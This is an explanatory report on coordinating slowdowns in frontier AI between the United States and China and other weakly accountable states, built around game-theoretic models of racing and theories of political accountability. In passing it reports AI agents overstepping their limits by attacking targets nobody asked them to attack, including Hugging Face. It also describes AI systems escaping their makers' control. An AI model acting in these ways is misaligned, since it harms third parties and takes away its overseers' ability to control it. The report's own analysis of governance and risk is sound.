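# Coordinating restraint in AI development among states when some governments are weakly accountable to their citizens

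## The problem and the case for pessimism

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Restraint means developing frontier AI more slowly, or within limits, to lower the risk of catastrophe. Racing means developing it at full speed to lead or to catch a rival. Restraint across borders needs the consent of governments, and some are much less constrained by their citizens than others. Accountability is weak where citizens, courts, legislatures and the press have little power to question, punish or remove those who govern. It varies by degree, even among democracies, and a government may be closely accountable to voters on taxes but to hardly anyone on secret military programmes. The question is whether these differences make joint restraint impossible, harder, or only different in form.

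### The calls for restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It said that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself. The tools would be used, in Nolan's words, "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,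 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

By September, Amodei thought it had become necessary to pace frontier AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face.

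Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, the United States and other democracies would also seek agreement with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while acknowledging how hard it is to verify compliance. The steps need not come strictly in that order. His doubt about whether coordination is possible concerns only the authoritarian governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) named China as the partner in the third step and insisted that the United States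 keep its export controls during the talks.

Other developers were receptive to Amodei's proposed slowdown, but governments were not. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Amodei had also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and Stan (2026) reported the predictable reply in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On 29 September, President Trump had six companies sign a one-page accord that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing, though the accord leaves room for later laws.

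### What restraint would consist of

People who call for pacing define it differently. Amodei uses it to mean that companies take enough time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm this, but not that training halts. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy existing AI, for example by capping the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems) that companies use for research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it by when AI above a specified level of capability comes into existence within a jurisdiction. The most restrictive option is a worldwide moratorium on frontier development until researchers can show that it is safe to continue,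 which Amodei rejects as infeasible and undesirable.

Each version requires inspectors to check something different. To enforce a cap on research compute, they need to know what chips are being used for, while enforcing a capability limit requires testing models, including unreleased ones. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) noted in mid-September that the industry had yet to decide whether "paced" should refer to capability thresholds, the allocation of compute, or how a company divides its resources between serving current models and developing new ones.

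### Who would have to agree

Few states would need to coordinate. The newsletter *America First* claims that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that China is the only other with a serious AI sector. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one but the lead in research at only a few months, so it would be rash to assume that China can't reach the frontier. Other countries matter more as hosts of data centres or suppliers of chipmaking equipment than as rivals. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked why coordination should be difficult when so few people would need to agree. Several heads of leading companies already say that the danger is grave, and it isn't obvious that China's leader would be unmoved by arguments or incentives.

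One obstacle is that no authority can order states to stop developing AI the way a government can order a company to stop. A treaty binds only the states that accept it. The United Nations Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China each hold a veto, so it cannot act against either of the two states that matter most. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written before the European Union adopted its AI Act, adds that power over the technology has moved into private companies and that most states fear strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. The title refers to its claim that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it.

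### Public goods and free riding

Economists have a standard account of why a group can fail to do what all its members want. Suppose ten households share a private lane full of potholes, and every $100 spent on repairs brings each household $30 of benefit, or $300 in total. If all ten pay $100, each receives $300 of benefit and comes out $200 ahead. But a household's own $100 brings it only $30 of benefit, whatever the neighbours do, so it is better off keeping its money and using the repairs others pay for. If every household reasons this way, nobody pays and the lane goes unrepaired.

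The mended lane is a public good because everyone can use it, including those who paid nothing, and one household's use leaves no less for the rest. Free riding means enjoying such a good while leaving others to pay for it. The unrepaired lane is a collective-action failure, in which each member of a group does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

A lower risk of AI catastrophe has the same character. As the Toda Peace Institute observes, a biological weapon designed with an AI model's help threatens people whatever their government's alignment. But a household that refuses to pay saves only $100 and gains no power over its neighbours, while a state that races as others hold back may gain a great deal, which strengthens the incentive to defect. A racing state also raises the danger to itself, which weakens that incentive, whereas a household that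 refuses to pay does no new damage to the road. Households can also sign a contract and take a defaulter to court, which states cannot do.

### The pessimistic argument

Pessimism about joint restraint is common. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) takes this view and looks for ways to make the race safer. Writers on AI policy usually defend one or two of the claims behind it. The argument below combines those claims and extends them to weakly accountable states in general.

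1. Each state gains by racing while others hold back.
2. Weakly accountable governments give less weight to harm done to their citizens.
3. Their promises cannot be believed.
4. Their violations cannot be detected in time.
5. Restraint fails unless every capable state takes part, and reluctant ones cannot be brought in.
6. Any authority strong enough to compel them would be dangerous itself.

Conclusion: no political system can coordinate caution among such states.

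The incentive to race creates the problem, and the other premises rule out solving it through a ruler's own caution, trust, inspection, a partial agreement, or force. The argument therefore needs nearly all of these premises. If inspectors could catch a violation early enough, for example, it would matter much less whether anyone believed a promise of restraint. The conclusion covers every possible political system, but the premises about detection and reluctant states describe present technology and bargaining power, both of which can change.

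Two of the premises are mainly empirical. Whether anyone can detect a violation in time (premise 4) depends on chips, data centres and intelligence services. Whether restraint needs every capable state, and whether pressure or payment can move the reluctant ones (premise 5), depends on what each state can build and what it needs from others. The other premises are fundamentally theoretical, because they derive a government's behaviour from assumptions about what it wants and what constrains it. Historical evidence can then support or count against the conclusions.

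Premise 1, that each state gains by racing, has the widest support. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applies the idea to companies, none of which can slow down alone without falling behind. Amodei applies it to countries. He argues, in a passage discussed in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, since a Chinese lead would allow China to dominate them militarily.

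The premise is weaker than it looks because its defenders mostly assume the payoffs it rests on. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks what it is leading in, how large the lead must be to matter, and how a better model turns into drones without factories, minerals and energy. Parrack argues that the United States has enough of a lead to slow down even alone. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability and leave room to use part of the advantage for safety. Parrack also acknowledges that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot, or that export controls might fail. The AI Futures Project adds that American pacing would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable. Even Amodei, by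 Mowshowitz's account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), now holds that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Whether racing is worthwhile at all once it endangers the racer is a question for game theory.

The claim that weakly accountable governments care less about harm to their citizens (premise 2) comes from an idea about political survival. Leaders must satisfy their winning coalition, the people whose support they need to stay in office. Where that group is small, harm to everyone else does little to threaten a leader's hold on office. In the AI debate, people usually assert this claim without defending it, as when Amodei writes that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". The American record of 2026 casts doubt on that contrast. Parrack reports that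 OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, and Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's leaders had dismissed internal warnings about safety months before OpenAI models started to break into outside systems. The theory also overlooks that an AI system that escapes control may threaten rulers as well as citizens, and rulers who ignore harm to citizens can still care about harm to themselves.

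The premise about promises (premise 3) depends on credible commitment, which is a promise that others can believe because the promiser would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A leader whom no court, parliament or newspaper can punish seems to have nothing to lose. Elected governments also have a commitment problem, since the next election may bring in a government that wants to withdraw. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that trust is not required. Restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too, but shared warning signs and enforceable brakes might provide that confidence. If so, the premise could be true and still give little reason for pessimism.

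That leaves much depending on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping to an agreement (premise 4). Present conditions support the pessimist here. Singer calls the science of verification nascent and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Compute can be physically inspected, as Just Security points out, but AI has no equivalent of the well-defined materials and processes that nuclear inspectors look for. The words "in time" are important because the danger is breakout, a secret or sudden return to full-speed development. Others must notice it within the response window, the time they have to act before the breakout becomes decisive. Imperfect inspection may be good enough if breakout takes years, but even very good inspection may be useless if it takes weeks.

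Premise 5 joins two claims that need separate support. The first is that restraint must include everyone capable. Leicht offers a version of this claim about companies, writing that if even one major developer defects, "we still face almost as much risk". The Toda Peace Institute makes a related case about states, and adds that a system that excludes much of the world will struggle to achieve either verification or legitimacy. But "every capable state" may for now mean two states, far fewer than the phrase suggests.

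Current proposals most directly contest the second claim, that nobody can bring in reluctant states. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agree that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten China with what they call throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Others would have democracies coordinate first. Beijing's refusal is also not necessarily final. Singer reads it as a product of geopolitics that may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

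Premise 6, that an enforcer would be dangerous, is the most theoretical. A body able to stop a great power from building AI would need to inspect its data centres and override its government, and no higher authority could check that body. But this objection applies only if restraint depends on compulsion. States also keep self-enforcing agreements, which each party prefers to keep because of what the others would do if it didn't. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world without an army. Just Security proposes a similar agency for AI, in which states would likewise share the technology's benefits in exchange for promising not to weaponise it. It concedes that the circumstances differ greatly, since states negotiated the nuclear agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt.

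## When it pays a state to hold back

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It can show when each state gains by racing while others hold back (premise 1) and when it doesn't. A player's best reply is the choice that serves it best given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is a best reply to everything the other player might do, so a player that has one doesn't need to predict the other's choice. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's. The equilibrium is stable because neither player can do better by changing course alone, though it may be bad for both.

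The potholed lane is a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) traces the game to two mathematicians at RAND, an American research organisation, who developed it in 1950. In the game, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so betrayal is the dominant strategy. Mutual betrayal is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both suspects would do better if both stayed silent.

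In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help and a rabbit if not, so hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both equilibria. The difficulty is being sure that the other hunter will help. Writers on AI also call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game. In another case, cooperation is dominant, so each player cooperates whatever it expects the other to do.

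### A worked example

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Two states each choose to race or to hold back. A state that races alone wins 10, and its rival loses 10. If both make the same choice, the balance between them stays at 0. A catastrophe costs each state C. Its probability is 0 if both hold back, 0.15 if one races and 0.20 if both race. Each state's own payoff is then:

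| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0 | −10 − 0.15C |
| **Race** | 10 − 0.15C | −0.20C |

If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice when 10 is more than 0.15C, so when C is below about 67. If the rival races, the danger already exists, and joining in raises the probability of catastrophe by only 0.05 while avoiding the loss of 10. Racing is then the better choice when 0.05C is less than 10, so when C is below 200.

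When C is below 67, racing is therefore dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 67 and 200 it is a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Above 200, restraint is dominant, and a state would hold back even while its rival raced. With C at 150, the full table is as follows, with state A's payoff first:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −32.5, −12.5 |
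| **A races** | −12.5, −32.5 | −30, −30 |

Neither state wants to race against a rival that holds back, because racing would lower its payoff from 0 to −12.5. But if A expects B to race, A races too, because its payoff is −30 if it races and −32.5 if it holds back.

The worse the catastrophe would be, the less confident A needs to be that B will hold back. When C is 150, holding back is the better choice for A if it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that B will do the same. When C is 100, A must put that chance above one half, and when C is 80, above three quarters.

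### From race to trust dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI avoids disaster equals the team's safety level. Each team also feels some enmity towards the others, measured from 0 to 1. At 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

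If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety is μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, e is their enmity, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity between the original two teams reduces the chance to zero.

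Armstrong and colleagues also found that if the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts corners to stay ahead. This result is about knowing how capable a rival is, not whether it is keeping a promise.

A team with an enmity below 1 would rather lose to a rival than see a disaster, but it may still cut corners to improve its chance of winning. Two teams with an enmity of 0.75 and μ at 1 run a one-in-three risk of disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

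In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that two beliefs used to justify a US race to superintelligence make racing far more dangerous to the racer. The beliefs are that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the project's data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the sudden leap in capability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to develop methods of control. If the makers kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government.

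Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from mutual racing, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. They also show how a state that understands the danger could still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It would then race, but it would hold back if it came to believe that the chance of China building one was below 10%.

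*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, calculates how likely doom must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. These thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because they concern whether a state would take advantage of a rival that is already holding back. The fear of losing matters when a state is unsure what its rival will do.

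### Roussel's four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, which they published in May, two states each choose to pause or to race, and four variables determine what is best for them:

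- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. A C of 2 means that catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence. The higher it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

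Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe if a state wins by racing, and none if it pauses and wins. The 15% is their judgement, based on expert surveys. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51% of researchers in a survey of more than 2,700 saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes that bad.

The model produces four "strategic worlds". In Safe Harmony, catastrophe would be so harmful that both states pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races, because the frontrunner's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues had already found something like Safe Harmony and Preemption. Roussel and colleagues get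 Trust and Subversion by letting the harm from catastrophe exceed the benefit of a safe win and by limiting each state to two choices, pausing or racing.

Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Assumptions | Mutual pause is stable when C exceeds | A state pauses even against a racer when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
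| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The states are in Preemption below the lower threshold, in Trust between the two thresholds, and in Safe Harmony above the higher one. A smaller prize and greater uncertainty both favour restraint. A lower risk of catastrophe makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, but this effect is partly offset because, in this model, a safer race is also slower and gives the racer less of an advantage.

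A lead can eliminate the Trust world. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states followed the same policy. Both states then race when C is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, only the laggard races, so it becomes the state that needs persuading. Above 3.6, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

These thresholds are low, since few people who take extinction seriously would consider it less than twice as bad as winning is good. But they depend on the model's assumption that even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely. A pausing state therefore has to wait longer but keeps its chance of winning. The thresholds would be higher for a government that expected a moratorium to last indefinitely or to leave it permanently in second place, because it would give up more by joining.

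Roussel and colleagues argue that states' perception of C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures; polls showing public alarm in the United States; the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit; and the AI safety institutes that several governments have since founded. This shows that governments have heard the warning. It is weaker evidence that any of them now fears catastrophe more than falling behind, and the accord that Trump had six companies sign in September 2026 suggests otherwise.

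### Models in which danger does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, comes to a much darker conclusion. Tan first posted the model in December 2025. Two players are developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform all human cognitive tasks, and each must decide when to deploy it. Deployment costs I and succeeds safely with probability π, in which case the prize is V. If it fails, both players suffer ruin, which costs each of them D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

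- for the leader, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower, −(1 − π)D

A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The loss from ruin, D, is the same whether the player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice. The player therefore deploys once the prize, V, exceeds I/π, where I is the cost of deployment and π is the probability that deployment is safe. Suppose that I is 1, π is 0.8 and D is 100. Each player will deploy for any prize above 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 26.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A larger D widens the region but does not delay deployment.

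The result depends on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy anyway and that its system will be just as dangerous. The worked example behaves the same way if the second racer adds no risk. If the probability of catastrophe is 0.15 whether one state races or both do, a state whose rival is racing gets −10 − 0.15C by holding back and −0.15C by racing, so racing is better by 10 however large C is.

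Abraham and colleagues make the same assumption about risk but reach a more hopeful result because they start earlier. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one before either knows what the other will do. If either accelerates, both bear the same fixed loss from catastrophe. Accelerating is dominant only if this loss is smaller than the expected gain from getting ahead of a cautious rival. Otherwise, the countries face a coordination game in which mutual caution is stable. A country still accelerates if it expects its rival to, but the rival has yet to choose, so an agreement might prevent it from accelerating. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues model the period before a race begins, while Tan's own model describes a race already under way.

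*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a related failure among firms. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, but checking the result still takes scarce human time, so firms can increasingly profit from deploying unchecked systems while everyone bears the risk. The paper recommends liability rules that would make firms bear that risk, but nobody can impose such rules on a superpower. If two states cared only about the gap in capability between them, the danger of a catastrophe that harmed both equally would not deter them either, because the gap would stay the same.

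Restraint between states may still be possible. A government that cared only about its relative position would be indifferent between mutual prosperity and mutual ruin, and it is hard to think of one that is. Tan's assumption could become realistic in the last stage of a race, when each side believes the other is about to deploy, but it doesn't obviously describe 2026. In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American government that treats Chinese deployment as inevitable is giving up the larger benefits of mutual restraint while China may still be willing to hold back.

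### How far the assumptions hold

All these models treat each competitor as a single actor with a single set of interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments are made up of people pursuing their own interests. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a visible success before the next one to a safer outcome after it. Rulers may also care less about harm to their citizens than about harm to themselves. A commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that, for an ageing leader, superintelligence might mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The prize could then be worth far more to the leader than to the country. The author replied that government decision-makers mostly aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be.

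More competitors also make disaster more likely in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional competitors to make a moratorium harder. For now, it may be roughly accurate to assume that only two states compete at the frontier.

The assumption that both sides agree about the danger is much less safe. In the example with C at 150, suppose state B puts the probability of catastrophe at only 2%, whether one state races or both do. If A holds back, B now expects to gain 7 by racing (10 minus 3). If A races, B expects to lose 3 by racing and 13 by holding back. B therefore does better by racing whatever A does. State A still believes in the original risks and would hold back if B did, but it can see that B will race, so it races too. One sceptical government is enough to make both states race, even though the game would be a stag hunt if they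 agreed about the risks. Persuading B that the danger is real could therefore do more for restraint than any penalty for cheating.

Each side may also accept that the danger is real but think itself the more careful developer, though they can't both be right. Tan shows that this belief adds a "saviour premium" to the value of developing advanced AI first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe (D) times the difference in perceived safety. If that loss is 100 and a state thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, the premium is 10. The premium grows with the severity of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of it may have the strongest reason to race. Amodei expresses this kind of belief when he contrasts careful American companies with careless Chinese projects.

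It is also doubtful that the prize would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and bring a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could keep up with a gradual improvement. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues add that unfounded fears of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. In the worked example, cutting the prize from 10 to 5 halves both thresholds, to about 33 and 100.

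A larger prize probably comes with a larger potential catastrophe, but the models generally let the two vary separately. An AI system that could overpower a nuclear state would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. A weaker system might be a smaller threat to humanity, although it could still help someone make a biological weapon. It is therefore hard to defend a race by arguing that AI will decide who rules the world while treating loss of control as a minor risk. This is the strongest part of Katzke and Futerman's case, and it doesn't depend on the numbers in their table.

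Their claim that the threat of war favours restraint is more open to dispute. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In this model, the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes competition and instability worse, while cumulative risk from misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. A threat of attack gives a state a reason not to start a dangerous project, but it also gives each side a reason to move first once it thinks the other has started.

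### Slowing down alone

A state with a large enough lead may not need an agreement to hold back. In the worked example, racing is attractive because it wins 10 or avoids losing 10. A leader that would stay in front even at a slower pace gains nothing by racing, so any risk of catastrophe is a reason to slow down until the lead runs out. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Even in Tan's model, a leader could ignore the pressure to go first and wait until deployment was worth the risk if it could verify that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time.

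Parrack's estimates of American compute suggest that the United States has some room of this kind, and it has more if Chinese developers depend on American models. *America First* calls this dependence speculative and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each non-American model's ability derives from the public capabilities of American ones. Chinese companies have pioneered techniques that American companies now use, so the dependence is at most partial. The newsletter adds that American companies could keep their lead by releasing new capabilities more slowly while continuing their internal research.

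Katzke and Futerman give reasons not to rely on a lead. A rival can keep pace by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can then run. Even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Stricter security might drive away talented researchers, and concentrating the work in a few protected sites would make it easier to destroy in a single attack. If security did keep spies out, the rival may decide to attack because it can no longer keep pace.

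A state that leads in AI seems to face less danger of attack if it is visibly slowing down than if it is racing towards superintelligence, because its rival has less to fear from it. Slowing down doesn't prevent theft, though, and a state that stops while its rival copies its work may lose its lead sooner than it expects.

In the Subversion world, a frontrunner that slows alone lowers the risk from its own systems but gives the laggard a better chance of winning with a dangerous one. An American slowdown could still be worthwhile if China's progress depends heavily on American models, because it would slow China too. If China can advance independently, the United States can use its lead to make its own systems safer, but it will need China's cooperation to remove the danger from Chinese ones.

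## How accountability changes a government's stake in caution

In the worked example, each state counted all the damage a catastrophe would do to it. But a state's leaders make its decisions, and some of them might escape much of the damage and stay in power. According to premise 2 of the pessimistic argument, this is more likely where accountability is weak, so weakly accountable governments give less weight to harm to their citizens.

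### What accountability means

The most detailed measures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based in Gothenburg, Sweden. Using its data, Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, define accountability as the limits a government faces in practice because it must justify its actions and because others can punish it. They distinguish three kinds:

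- Vertical accountability is to voters. It depends on whether elections are free and fair, how many people can vote, whether the head of government is elected, and whether opposition parties can operate independently.
- Horizontal accountability is to other parts of the state. It depends on whether courts are independent and the government obeys them, and whether the legislature and other oversight bodies question and investigate the executive.
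- Diagonal accountability is to the press and civil society. It depends on whether journalists can criticise the government, people can speak freely, and organisations can form without repression.

Voters can remove a government but see little of its daily work. Journalists who expose misconduct need voters, courts or legislators to punish it. A secret AI project escapes most of these checks in any country, because journalists can't easily report on it and voters can't judge it. That leaves oversight to the few legislators and officials who know about it.

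Countries that score well on one kind of accountability usually score well on the others, but the scores of less accountable countries are more uneven. In 2016, Iran had fairly strong oversight bodies for a country with low accountability overall. Bangladesh had weak horizontal accountability, but its civil society was strong enough to bring its diagonal score close to the world average.

Accountability differs from state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share sale days before trading was due to begin. A government with that much power over companies could probably slow its AI developers more easily than Washington could. But Chinese citizens have little power to make their government do so, or to stop it from lifting the restrictions later.

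Accountability differs from legitimacy, which is people's acceptance of a government's right to rule, and from benevolence, which is a government's concern for its people's welfare. An unaccountable ruler who is popular and cares about citizens may be as cautious as any elected government, but citizens can do little if that ruler or a successor stops caring.

### The United States and China

V-Dem's annual report uses a broader measure, the Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections and political freedoms with checks on the executive. Typically, five or more experts rate each indicator that relies on expert judgement. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives China a score of 0.04 for 2025, ranking it 171st out of 179 countries. The United States fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, and from 20th place to 51st. V-Dem's uncertainty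 range for the latest American score is 0.51 to 0.62.

Much of the American decline was in horizontal accountability. V-Dem's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century, and its measure of judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. The scores for elections did not change, because V-Dem reassesses them only in election years. These scores are for the end of 2025, before the midterm elections of November 2026.

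Other organisations recorded a much smaller decline. According to Pew Research Center, Freedom House lowered its score for the United States from 84 to 81 out of 100, and the Economist Intelligence Unit lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65 out of 10. In a commentary printed with the V-Dem report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call some of the report's conclusions overstated, particularly those about the global decline. But they too describe the American decline as the largest in the country's history.

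The United States is still far more accountable than China. But for AI, the weakening of Congress may matter more than the stability of elections, because voters depend on its investigations to learn what the executive does in secret.

### From Kant to the winning coalition

The idea that accountability makes governments careful goes back at least to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), in which the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that citizens will hesitate to consent to a war because they would have to fight it, pay for it and repair the damage. A ruler who treats the state as personal property can start one for trivial reasons, because war does not disrupt life at court. Kant wanted the executive to be separate from the legislature and distrusted direct rule by the majority, so his argument concerns horizontal accountability as much as elections.

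Bättig and Bernauer (2009), in *National Institutions and Global Public Goods*, note that most research finds that democracies are more peaceful towards each other, but that scholars dispute whether they are more peaceful in general. The finding about pairs of democracies offers little reassurance about the United States and China.

Kant's argument also depends on citizens noticing the harm. War brings taxes and casualties, whereas an AI race first brings investment and useful products, and its main harm is a possible disaster later. And no one asks citizens for consent before a company trains a new model.

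Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed a more general theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs. A leader can reward the coalition with private goods, such as money, jobs and contracts, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

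The size of a leader's coalition determines whether public projects or private payments are the cheaper way to keep its support. Suppose a leader has $100 million, which could fund a public project worth $500 to each resident. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the leader could instead pay them $100,000 each, which they would much prefer. If it has 10 million members, the payments come to only $10 each, so the project is the better way to keep their support. The leader should switch to the project once the coalition exceeds 200,000 members, because each payment would then be less than $500.

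The size of the selectorate matters because it affects loyalty. A supporter who helps to overthrow the leader may not have a place in the next coalition. The chance of being included is one in 1,000 if the new leader picks 1,000 people at random from a selectorate of a million, but one in two if the new leader needs half the selectorate. Supporters in the first system have more to lose by defecting, so the leader can keep them loyal while spending less on them and on everyone else.

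The Central Committee of China's Communist Party, which has about 200 full members, formally elects the party's leader. In the United States, about 77 million people voted for the winner of the 2024 presidential election. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people each leader depends on, since a Chinese leader also depends on generals and officials, and an American president on donors and party allies.

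The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the original tests did not properly separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general, and that many of the results did not hold in a better test.

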